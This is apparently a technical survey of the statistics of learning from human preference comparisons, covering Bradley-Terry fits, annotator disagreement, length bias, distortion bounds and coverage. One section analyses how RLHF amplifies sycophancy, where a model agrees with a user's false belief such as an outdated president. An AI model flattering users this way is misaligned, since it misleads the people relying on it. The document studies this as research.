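Chatbot Arena is a website where people see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Xing applied the cycle test to a public set of 57,477 of these votes. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 per cent of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. Xing then took the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. This graph has 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent cycles.

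Random variation alone would keep the sums from being exactly zero. To allow for this, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. In the real data, the part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2 per cent of their weighted sum of squares. The simulations averaged 2.5 per cent, and few reached 4.2 per cent (p = 0.008). We can therefore reject the hypothesis that a single score per model, combined with Bradley-Terry noise, produced the votes.

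But the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling noise. The corrected loss corresponds to a typical error of about 0.085 in the log-odds, or about two percentage points in the win rate for two evenly matched models. Errors this small matter mainly for close pairs. In the three-item example, the loss is about the same at e = 0.05, where people choose A over B 51 per cent of the time but the fit still puts B first.

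The result also depends on how ties are counted. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens the evidence to p = 0.06, and the result is no longer significant if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties weaken the pattern by pulling all the log-odds towards zero. With ties excluded, the result holds for minimum counts of 50 votes (p = 0.046) and 200 votes (p = 0.008) per pair.

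Pooling votes across different kinds of prompts can also violate Bradley-Terry, even without uneven attention. Suppose models A, B and C have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 on coding prompts but are equally good on all others, and half the prompts involve coding. Votes follow Bradley-Terry on each kind of prompt. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69 per cent of the time, B beats C 69 per cent and A beats C 74 per cent. The log-odds are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05, so they sum to 0.55 around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A, whereas a single score per model would require a sum of zero. A reward model takes the prompt as input and could score coding answers separately, so evidence against a single score per language model doesn't show that a reward model would fail in the same way.

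### When annotators disagree

Pooling votes from people with different preferences can also change the ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if every pair is compared equally often, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that people choose an output over another one drawn at random. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

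The proof relies on the fact that, in the best fit without regularisation, each output's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. Otherwise, raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. Since predicted wins rise with the reward, the output with more wins gets the higher reward. This also explains Xing's example, where A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 64 per cent when e = 0.4.

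The next table gives an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues in which nobody makes an error. Utility here means how good an output is for one person. The Borda count also compares each output with itself and counts that comparison as an even split.

| Output | Utility for 60% of people | For 30% | For 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
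| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time. Yet B ranks first because it beats C 90 per cent of the time. The choice probabilities are almost the same as in Xing's example at e = 0.4, but there the pattern came from inattention and here it comes from disagreement. A developer who saw only the pooled choices couldn't tell which was the cause.

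A reward model can also miss a minority's strong preference when the comparisons contain no cycle to reveal the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 20 per cent of users gain 10 from the information and the rest lose 1, including it has an average benefit of 1.2. The comparisons still favour leaving it out by 4 to 1, because each one records which answer a person prefers, but not by how much.

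The pooled fit does rank outputs by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, except for some unusual distributions. This condition fails in the table because people disagree far more about A than about C. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds how much average utility the Borda rule can lose, a question covered in the next section. Ratings would recover the average if everyone used the same scale, but people rarely do. Maximising the average also gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

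Adding an output to the comparisons can change how a Borda ranking orders the others. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 votes to 2. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) finds a similar problem when votes are pooled over prompts instead of people. There, the strategy with the highest total utility loses because it is not the best on any prompt.

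Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model receives no information about which standard applied. The team then tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7 per cent of these pairs, and one trained on both sets of labels did so in 25.1 per cent.

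Their remedy is to fit a distribution of rewards for each answer and use a low value from it as the score, so that an answer on which the standards conflict gets a lower score. One version, which used the first percentile, scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4 per cent of the time. It predicted which answer people found more helpful with 66.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model trained on both sets. This helps with known conflicts between standards, but it doesn't determine whose preferences should count when people disagree.

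### Errors that point the same way

A consistent bias passes the cycle test. If labellers act as though each output had a bonus b on top of its true reward, the log-odds are still differences between two scores, one per output, so they sum to zero around every cycle. The reward model learns the true reward plus the bonus. Suppose a short, accurate answer has a reward of 1 and a long, inaccurate one has a reward of 0, but labellers act as though length adds 1.5. They choose the long answer 62 per cent of the time, and more labels make the developer more confident that the long answer is better.

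Length is the best-documented candidate for such a bonus. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen answers are slightly longer on average, though length alone predicts people's choices poorly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier findings that longer answers are slightly over-represented among chosen ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies this skew. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that structured formatting and jargon were also more common in the answers people chose, in a sample of 2,500 training examples.

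Not all of this is error, because longer answers often contain more useful detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether true preferences are independent of length. Corrections can also go too far. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of reducing the link between length and reward also lowered accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates length from quality by varying the length of answers to school mathematics questions without changing whether they are correct. An older reward model favoured the longer answers, while some of the best recent ones penalised them.

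Training can turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a bias towards answers that agree with a user's false belief, such as the belief that Jacob Zuma is still president. They show that training increases agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. If the reference policy agrees 30 per cent of the time and the learned reward is 0.5 higher for every agreeing answer, the best policy under the penalised objective agrees 41 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 76 per cent with β = 0.25. If the reference policy almost never agreed, its behaviour would change much less.

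Removing unreliable annotators may change the average rating, which would stay roughly the same if their errors were random. In an analysis of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The excluded people may also have held different views, so the shift isn't a direct measure of error. Consistent annotators can be biased too. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer each time, even if the developer meant something else.

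An AI labeller can make such errors harder to average out. Different people's biases partly cancel when their labels are pooled, but a single model applies the same bias to every label. Using several models helps only if their biases differ. A bias towards the first answer shown is easier to handle, because the developer can present each pair in both orders. If that bias adds 1 to the first answer's log-odds and the true gap is also 1, the better answer wins 69 per cent of the time across both orders, instead of 73, so the gap looks smaller but still favours the better answer. Swapping the order does not reduce a bias towards longer answers, because an answer's length is the same in either position.

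Some synthetic datasets skip the judgement altogether and label a strong model's answers as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two answers are drawn independently for each prompt, Bradley-Terry fits exactly, and the reward of an answer is

log( probability under the strong model / probability under the weak model ).

This reward measures how typical an answer is of the strong model. If the strong model uses bullet points in 60 per cent of its answers and the weak one in 20 per cent, and they don't otherwise differ, an answer with bullet points gets a reward 1.8 higher than one without, even if no reader prefers bullet points.

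## What can no number of comparisons reveal?

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't reveal how good an answer is in absolute terms. They also can't reveal how much better one answer is than another, unless the developer knows how the noise depends on the reward gap. Neither matters if the model can give its best answer to every prompt. But if it has to do worse on some prompts to do better on others, training it well requires knowing which improvements matter most. In the worst case, training such a model on comparisons alone makes it many times less useful than it could have been.

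### A separate constant for every prompt

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no choice probability, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, the rewards could rise by 10 for every answer to the South African prompt and fall by 5 for every answer to a cooking question. Even unlimited comparisons therefore leave one unknown constant for each prompt.

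By the test of Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier, the unknown constant for each prompt is harmless when ranking models by average reward, because every model answers every prompt and the constants shift all the averages equally. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two reward functions rank all possible models identically only if one equals the other times a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt.

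They do matter for absolute questions, such as whether an answer meets the safety threshold discussed earlier or where a model needs more work. If a model's answers about medicine are all poor and its answers about cooking are all excellent, the comparisons within each topic can look the same.

Each prompt has its own unknown constant only because labellers never compare answers to different prompts. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) studies a setting in which people can compare any two of an agent's attempts at a task. Its method compares new attempts with one fixed attempt, which leaves a single unknown constant for the whole problem.

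### Gaps of unknown size

When the link function is unknown, comparisons can fail to determine the best policy. In the earlier example with three outputs, the same choice percentages were consistent with rewards for A, B and C of 2.5, 2 and 0 under Bradley-Terry, and 2.1, 1.1 and 0 under another link function.

Suppose one policy always produces B, while another produces A 60 per cent of the time and C otherwise. The policy that always produces B has the higher average reward under Bradley-Terry, at 2 against 1.5, but the lower one under the other link function, at 1.1 against 1.26. More comparisons of A, B and C would make the percentages more precise, but both explanations would still fit them.

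Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine even if the developer knows that the link function is one of two candidates. It can also be impossible to determine if choices contain no noise. They also prove that if the link function is known and its slope stays above some minimum, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons, with no more trials in the environment than they would need with numerical rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) addresses the case where the developer knows only that preference rises with reward. Given the first result, any guarantee in that case must depend on some further condition.

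The table shows what unlimited comparisons within each prompt can settle.

| Noise | Best answer to each prompt | Trade-offs between prompts | Absolute quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with the same scale for every prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| One unknown link function for all prompts | Yes | In some cases | No |
| None | Yes | Only if one policy is at least as good on every prompt | No |

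### Which flaw should the model fix?

Suppose a model answers "Jacob Zuma" to the South African prompt and uses a clumsy phrase in a reply about cooking. Further training could correct either one, but the model lacks the capacity for both. Labellers prefer the right name to the wrong one and the smooth phrase to the clumsy one, so the data contain one win for each correction. The data would be the same whether correcting the name was worth 5 and correcting the phrase 0.2, or the other way round.

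Whitfill and Slocum turn this into an impossibility theorem. They take two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one of them, and two sets of preferences that agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both sets produce the same noiseless comparisons, so an algorithm has to pick the same model for both, and for one set that model is the worse one. Therefore, no algorithm that uses only such comparisons, including RLHF and DPO, can always find the best model.

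"Always" is a demanding standard, and the proof doesn't show how often the problem arises or how serious it is. The proof also requires a conflict between prompts. If a model could correct both the name and the phrase, it would be enough to know which answer is better for each prompt.

To see whether such conflicts occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Limited model capacity could explain this, but so could imperfect generalisation from limited data.

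### Prompts as voters

The loss can grow with the number of capabilities a model has. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi treat a pretrained model as a collection of capabilities and further training as routing each query to one of them. They base this on experiments in which training on a single example, or on faulty reasoning, still improved a model, which suggests that the training brought out abilities the model already had. In their framework, the model sorts queries into a limited number of internal states and chooses a capability for each state, so queries that share a state get the same capability.

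This resembles an election in which the queries are voters, the capabilities are candidates and each internal state is a district that must choose a winner. A voter can rank the candidates but can't report how much the result matters. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three queries, three capabilities and a model that can't tell the queries apart. These utilities, which here measure how good a capability's answer is for a query, fit their example:

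| Query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

C is never the best choice for a query, but it has the highest total utility. The Borda count, and therefore RLHF, picks A. A different voting rule could pick C, but it would also pick C if C's utility were 0.1 on every query instead of 0.9, because every comparison would come out the same. C's total would then be only 0.3, so no rule based only on these comparisons can be right in both cases.

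Researchers measure such losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves using comparisons. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, distortion is at least on the order of √m, where m is the number of capabilities. This holds even with unlimited noiseless comparisons, provided there are far more queries than the model can tell apart.

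To illustrate the proof, suppose there are 100 capabilities and the queries are divided at random into ten groups. Each group has a different favourite capability, and the other capabilities are ranked in the same fixed order for every query. With enough queries, the model can't learn a routing that separates the groups, so about a tenth of the queries sent to each internal state come from each group. In each state, the trained model chooses at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time, because its choice probabilities can't add up to more than one.

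Now suppose that the group with this neglected favourite gets a utility of 1 from it and almost nothing from any other capability. Queries in the other nine groups get about 0.01 from every capability, with tiny differences that preserve their rankings. The comparisons are consistent with these utilities. The trained model's average utility is at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019,

while always using the neglected capability would give

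0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The ratio is 5.7. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, the same calculation gives about 51.

These utilities are the worst ones for whatever the algorithm chose, so the theorem shows what can happen, not what usually does. Nobody knows how many capabilities a real model has in this sense, and the bound becomes trivial as the number of internal states approaches the number of queries. A model that could route each query separately would again need only the order of the answers.

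Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to check and revise its reasoning, may be a real example of a useful strategy that loses most comparisons. Suppose backtracking raises utility by 1 on the 10 per cent of problems it rescues, and lowers it by 0.05 on the rest by making the answers tediously long. It then raises average utility by 0.055 but loses 90 per cent of comparisons. A model that could identify hard problems in advance could backtrack only on those, but in the researchers' analysis of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, most backtracking served no purpose.

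They also chose two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the labeller. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Both answers were always correct, so the test shows that this labeller prefers answers without unnecessary backtracking, but not how backtracking would fare when some direct answers are wrong.

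### Why a known noise model may not help

If noise reveals the size of gaps, it should be possible to weigh one query against another. Theorem 3.4 of Zhao and colleagues gives a case where this fails even though the noise model is known. In this case,

P(A chosen over B) = u(A) / ( u(A) + u(B) ),

where u is utility. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward equal to log u, so the odds of choosing A equal the ratio of the two utilities.

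Suppose that on one prompt the clumsy phrase has a utility of 0.01 and the smooth one 0.02, while on another the wrong name has 0.5 and the right one 1. Labellers prefer the better answer by 2 to 1 on both prompts, although the gain is 0.01 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Even unlimited choices reveal only the ratios within a prompt and not its overall scale, because multiplying all its utilities by 50 changes no ratio.

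The proof uses this freedom to give queries in one group a large scale and all other queries a tiny one. It picks a group whose favourite gets at most 1/k of the trained model's choices, where k is the number of groups. As before, such a group always exists. The model then reaches about 1/k of the achievable utility. Since k can be as large as the number of capabilities, the bound grows in proportion to m instead of √m.

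This is the same constant for each prompt as before, but here it does harm, because adding a constant to log u multiplies u. If choices depend on differences in utility, as RLHF assumes when it maximises the average reward, the constants cancel and the comparisons reveal the trade-offs, so the theorem doesn't contradict the positive results for that case. But the two cases can produce exactly the same choices, so a developer can't tell, even from a perfect fit to the data, whether to maximise the average of the reward or the average of its exponential.

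Whitfill and Slocum have a more practical reason to doubt that choice frequencies measure importance. Nearly everyone would prefer correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry gives both improvements a similar reward gap because people spot both reliably. They add that most datasets compare each pair only once, so its choice frequency is unknown. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs.

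### When people disagree

The voters can also be people with different preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses according to Bradley-Terry, with rewards equal to utility times the reward range R. Each person makes one comparison. Even with infinitely many people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

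(R/2) × (1 + e^(−R)) / (1 − e^(−R))

when there are many outputs. The formula gives 1.08 for a range of 1, 2.07 for a range of 4 and 5.0 for a range of 10.

Their proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. In an example with R = 10, 4.8 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for output A and 0 for every other output. The rest have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for every other output. When A is compared with another output, almost everyone in the small group chooses A, while the large group chooses the other output 52.5 per cent of the time. Overall, the choices split 50–50, as they do between any two other outputs. No one can tell from these choices which output is A, even though its average utility is 0.048 and that of every other output is 0.0095.

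The small group loses out because a choice probability can't rise above 1, however strongly a person feels. More comparisons from the same people could help, since unlimited comparisons by one person would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant. With one comparison per person, the developer sees only the mixture of people's choices. A dataset with one comparison per prompt has much the same problem if the model can't tell the prompts apart.

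How much is lost also depends on the training method. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, and it achieves the lower bound exactly. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is at least about R for large R, even when the policy can move freely away from the reference policy. If the policy has to stay close to the reference, distortion can grow exponentially with R. Their example depends on people mostly comparing outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. It is still unknown whether this can happen when the compared outputs come from the reference policy.

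Noise makes these bounds less pessimistic than those for noiseless choices. The limit for Nash learning depends on the reward range but not on the number of outputs, whereas without noise, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of outputs.

A developer who knows something about each user can often do better than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that accounts for which groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, their method matches the best possible distortion bound within every group at once. If a group's members share a favourite answer, and the policy can move far enough from the reference to give it, distortion in that group approaches 1.

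A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to generate one noiseless comparison per person. The method's average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. The theory sets no limit on distortion for noiseless choices, so these values are far below the worst case. But the policies had to stay fairly close to random choice, and with only four coffees there was little room for a very bad result.

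### Asking how much an improvement matters

Developers can recover much of the missing information by asking different questions. In the two-prompt example, they could ask a labeller whether correcting the president's name matters more than improving the phrase. One answer is enough to choose between those two changes, but weighing one serious error against many small flaws still requires knowing how much each matters.

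Choices between lotteries can reveal how much more a labeller values one improvement than another. A labeller could choose between improving a phrase for certain and correcting a name with probability q. If the two seem equally good at q = 4 per cent, improving the phrase is worth 4 per cent as much as correcting the name, assuming that the labeller weighs probabilities in proportion to their size. Seven consistent answers, each halving the possible range, would locate this value of q to within one percentage point. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries for future work but did not test them.

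Labellers could also declare a tie unless one answer is much better. The wrong name would then decide the comparison, and the clumsy phrase would be ignored. Zhao and colleagues note that this works only for a narrow set of tasks, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails.

They also cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant if each voter ranks the candidates and also gives numerical values for some of them. The number of values each voter gives is proportional to log² m. With 100 capabilities, log₂² m is about 44, ignoring the constant factor. The values must mean the same thing for every query. A scale from 1 to 5 stars may not achieve that, because a 5 on a trivial question can matter less than a 3 on a medical one.

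Whitfill and Slocum used money as the common scale. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset, stating the most they would pay for the better answer over the worse one. In some cases, they instead valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement. One labeller gave 6.34 for replacing "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures, but 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family". The labellers estimated that stating an amount added 6 to 10 per cent to the time per pair.

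The team then modified DPO to use the amounts. For each pair, the new method minimises

( β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)] − w )²,

where w is the stated amount and β is the usual penalty weight. Pairs with large amounts pull harder on the policy. The researchers prove that reward learning from such amounts finds the best model when the data cover all pairs and the amounts measure value accurately.

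| Test | DPO | With stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks held-out pairs correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

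The top row is the strongest evidence. In 401 trials, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that they could also say which model they preferred overall. The gain of 7 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4. Plain choices were already enough in 83 per cent of the trials, which suggests that the impossibility theorem describes a minority of cases, at least with so few prompts.

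The other rows come from full training runs and are much less certain. Both methods ranked held-out pairs barely better than a coin toss, and the researchers report no error bars for these tests. The results also depended heavily on the penalty weight, β. With a smaller β, the new method's accuracy rose to 65 per cent and DPO's was 50 per cent. With a larger β, both fell to 34 per cent, well below chance.

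The new method had a clearer advantage in a simulation where a reward model supplied the exact gap for each pair. Its average reward was 50 per cent higher than that of DPO, which was trained only on which answer was better. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the simulated gaps contained no human error, whereas the labellers agreed with one another on only about 67 per cent of a small set of shared pairs.

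Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley-Terry, because the distribution of the amounts is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This is weak evidence, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in judgements of a given pair but does not restrict how reward gaps vary between pairs.

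## How many comparisons does it take to get a good policy?

The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on coverage, which is how well the compared outputs represent those a good policy would produce. If coverage is poor, a reward model can be accurate on nearly every pair in the data and still lead training towards a bad output. Developers can guard against this by treating uncertain rewards as low. If they can collect new comparisons as the policy improves, they may need far fewer in total.

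### When the highest estimated reward is a mistake

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1. Labellers compare A with B 10,000 times but C with B only three times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27 per cent chance of winning each comparison and an 18 per cent chance of winning at least two of the three. The table shows a case where C wins two. The last column gives the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

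| Output | True reward | Result against B | Estimated reward | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6,225 wins in 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B | 0 | | 0 (fixed) | 0 |
| C | −1 | 2 wins in 3 | 0.69 | −2.3 |

A developer who picks the output with the highest estimated reward gets C, the worst output, and loses 1.5 in reward. Yet the typical error in the reward gap over all 10,003 comparisons is about 0.03, because only three of them involve C. More comparisons of A with B would reduce this average error without changing the choice.

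Optimisation makes such mistakes more likely because it searches for high estimates. With 20 outputs like C, each compared with B three times, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one won two or more comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which picks the output with the highest fitted reward, can fail no matter how many comparisons are used to fit the reward. Their example has four outputs with rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, which depend on shared features. All but one of the comparisons are between the first two outputs, and the last is between the second and the third. The second output wins that last comparison 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the fit ranks the first two outputs above the others, so the policy picks one of them and its reward is at least 1 below the best output's. The average loss therefore stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

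The best output in this example appears in no comparison. But it differs from the third output by the same feature that separates the first from the second, so the data show it is better than the third. A more cautious method can use that information.

### Choosing by the lower limit

A pessimistic method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward and picks the policy with the highest result. In the table, the developer chooses by the last column and picks A. If C had won all three comparisons, its estimated reward would be infinite, but its lower limit would be only −0.9.

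Write J(π) for the true average reward of a policy π and L(π) for its lower limit. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest lower limit. As long as the lower limits are valid,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*).

The reward lost, J(π*) − J(π̂), is therefore at most J(π*) − L(π*). This bound depends only on how well the data determine the best policy's reward. In the example, the loss can't exceed 0.5 − 0.46 = 0.04, even though C's reward is almost unknown.

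For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, Zhu and colleagues build the allowance from their bound on the estimation error, which an earlier section gave. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average reward lost ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ] × √( uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u ).

C, n, γ and Σ mean the same as in the earlier bound. The vector u is the average feature vector of the best policy's outputs, minus a fixed reference vector v.

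The last factor measures coverage and is large when the compared pairs rarely differ in the direction u. In the three-output example, with B's features as v, it is about 1 because A is the best output. If C were the best, it would be about 58, and the same guarantee would require about 3,300 times as many comparisons.

The coverage factor includes the reference vector v because comparisons reveal only differences between outputs. Without v, a feature that all the outputs share could make the factor infinite, even though it has no effect on the choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

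The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. It can still miss a better policy that the data cover poorly. If C's true reward were 1.5 and C won two of its three comparisons, the method would choose A and earn 1 less reward than it would by choosing C.

A lower bound shows that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable. If the coverage factor can be as large as Λ, every method has a worst-case loss of at least

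c × Λ × √(d/n),

where c is a constant, d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is at least of order dΛ². Doubling Λ therefore takes four times as many comparisons for the same loss.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three outputs each. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons include the first output, or 2 per cent when Λ = 10. On each prompt, the first output is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second. If the difference is about Λ√(d/n), there are too few comparisons to tell which is better, and any method will choose wrongly on a substantial share of the prompts.

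Zhu and colleagues simulated their four-output example with 10 to 500 comparisons. With more comparisons, the fitted rewards became more accurate on the compared pairs, but the greedy policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero.

The method is hard to apply directly to a neural network. For rewards that aren't linear in the weights, the estimation bound has a term that doesn't shrink with more data. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty in RLHF as a practical substitute. Suppose the reference policy produces C 0.1 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. With the estimated rewards in the table, the best penalised policy produces C 0.15 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 8.7 per cent at β = 0.05. But the penalty depends on how often the reference policy produces an output, not on how often labellers have compared it. It is a good substitute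 only when the outputs the reference policy rarely produces are also the ones labellers have rarely compared, as is the case when the compared outputs come from the reference policy.

### Would observed rewards make it easier?

The coverage problem remains even when the algorithm observes rewards. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, which is mainly about learning from numerical rewards, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe limited coverage as a fundamental difficulty whenever an algorithm has to learn from a fixed dataset.

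When an algorithm can try things for itself, we can count both its trials in the environment and the questions it puts to people. Wang and colleagues show that learning from comparisons requires no more trials than learning from numerical rewards, but their result does not cover the number of questions. They obtain it by placing an interface between the human judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

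The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better the new attempt is than a fixed reference attempt. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, people compare the two attempts many times. The interface then uses the link function to convert the win rate into a reward gap and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

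The learning algorithm must tolerate reward errors up to some size g. The number of questions is then at most of the order of

D² / (α² g²),

apart from logarithms. Here α is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible gaps. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations it can take before the remaining rewards become predictable. For linear rewards it is roughly the number of features.

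Suppose a task has 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per attempt, and people compare single actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 5 million attempts and, with α = 0.2, about 600 million questions to get within 0.1 of the best total reward. If the reward depended on 5 features instead of a separate value for each of the 50 state-action pairs, about 6 million questions would be enough.

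Learning from comparisons therefore adds little work when the reward is simple and most of the work is in running trials, as it may be in robotics. For a language model, a trial is a generated answer, which takes much less work than a human judgement, so the number of questions matters more than the number of trials. These figures are upper bounds for one method, and the real requirement could be much lower.

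One alternative is to have people judge every attempt, but then the workload would grow with the number of trials and training would have to pause for each answer. Another is to fit a complete reward model first, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This avoids the pauses but requires data with good coverage, and Wang and colleagues note that collecting such data from scratch involves exploration at least as hard as the original learning problem.

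They also cover preferences that no reward can represent, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The aim is then to find a policy that no other policy beats on average, as in Nash learning. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a two-player game, and existing methods for multi-agent reinforcement learning can be adapted to find it.

### Raising the standard of comparison

The factor 1/α² becomes very large when people compare outputs that differ greatly in quality. Under Bradley-Terry, it grows exponentially with the reward gap and reaches about 500 million at a gap of 10. Chen and colleagues avoid this growth with SE-POPO, a method that compares the policy's outputs with progressively better ones.

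Training has one interval for each unit of the reward range R. Within an interval, one answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed policy called the sampler. The policy learned in one interval becomes the sampler for the next.

Suppose the reference policy gives answers with a reward of 0 and the best answer has a reward of 10. Against the reference answers, an answer with a reward of 3 wins 95 per cent of the time and the best answer wins almost always. Comparisons with the reference answers therefore make it easy to find answers with a reward of 3 but very hard to find better ones. Once the sampler gives answers with a reward of 3, answers that beat them 95 per cent of the time have a reward of about 6, and in the next interval the policy reaches 9. The remaining gap of 1 is then easy to detect, as in the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 9.

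The proof relies on a lemma about answers that are at most one unit better than the sampler's. For these answers, the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win rate, so a factor linear in R replaces the exponential one.

SE-POPO also adds a bonus to reward functions that predict a high win rate against the sampler, which encourages the policy to try uncertain outputs. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, but this optimism works when new comparisons can correct a mistaken estimate. In the three-output example, another hundred comparisons of C with B would almost certainly show that B is better.

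To get within ε of the best average reward, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons of the order of

d R⁷ log(M/δ) / ε²,

apart from further logarithms. Here M is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features that determine the choice probabilities. The main theorem assumes that these probabilities are linear in the features and that the penalty weight is very small.

R⁷ is still a large factor. At R = 10 it is 10 million, while e^R is only about 22,000, and R⁷ stays larger until R reaches about 21. If the exponential factor is instead e^(2R), which comes from squaring the error factor, the crossover is at about R = 6.6. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but it gives little guidance on how many labels a developer should buy.

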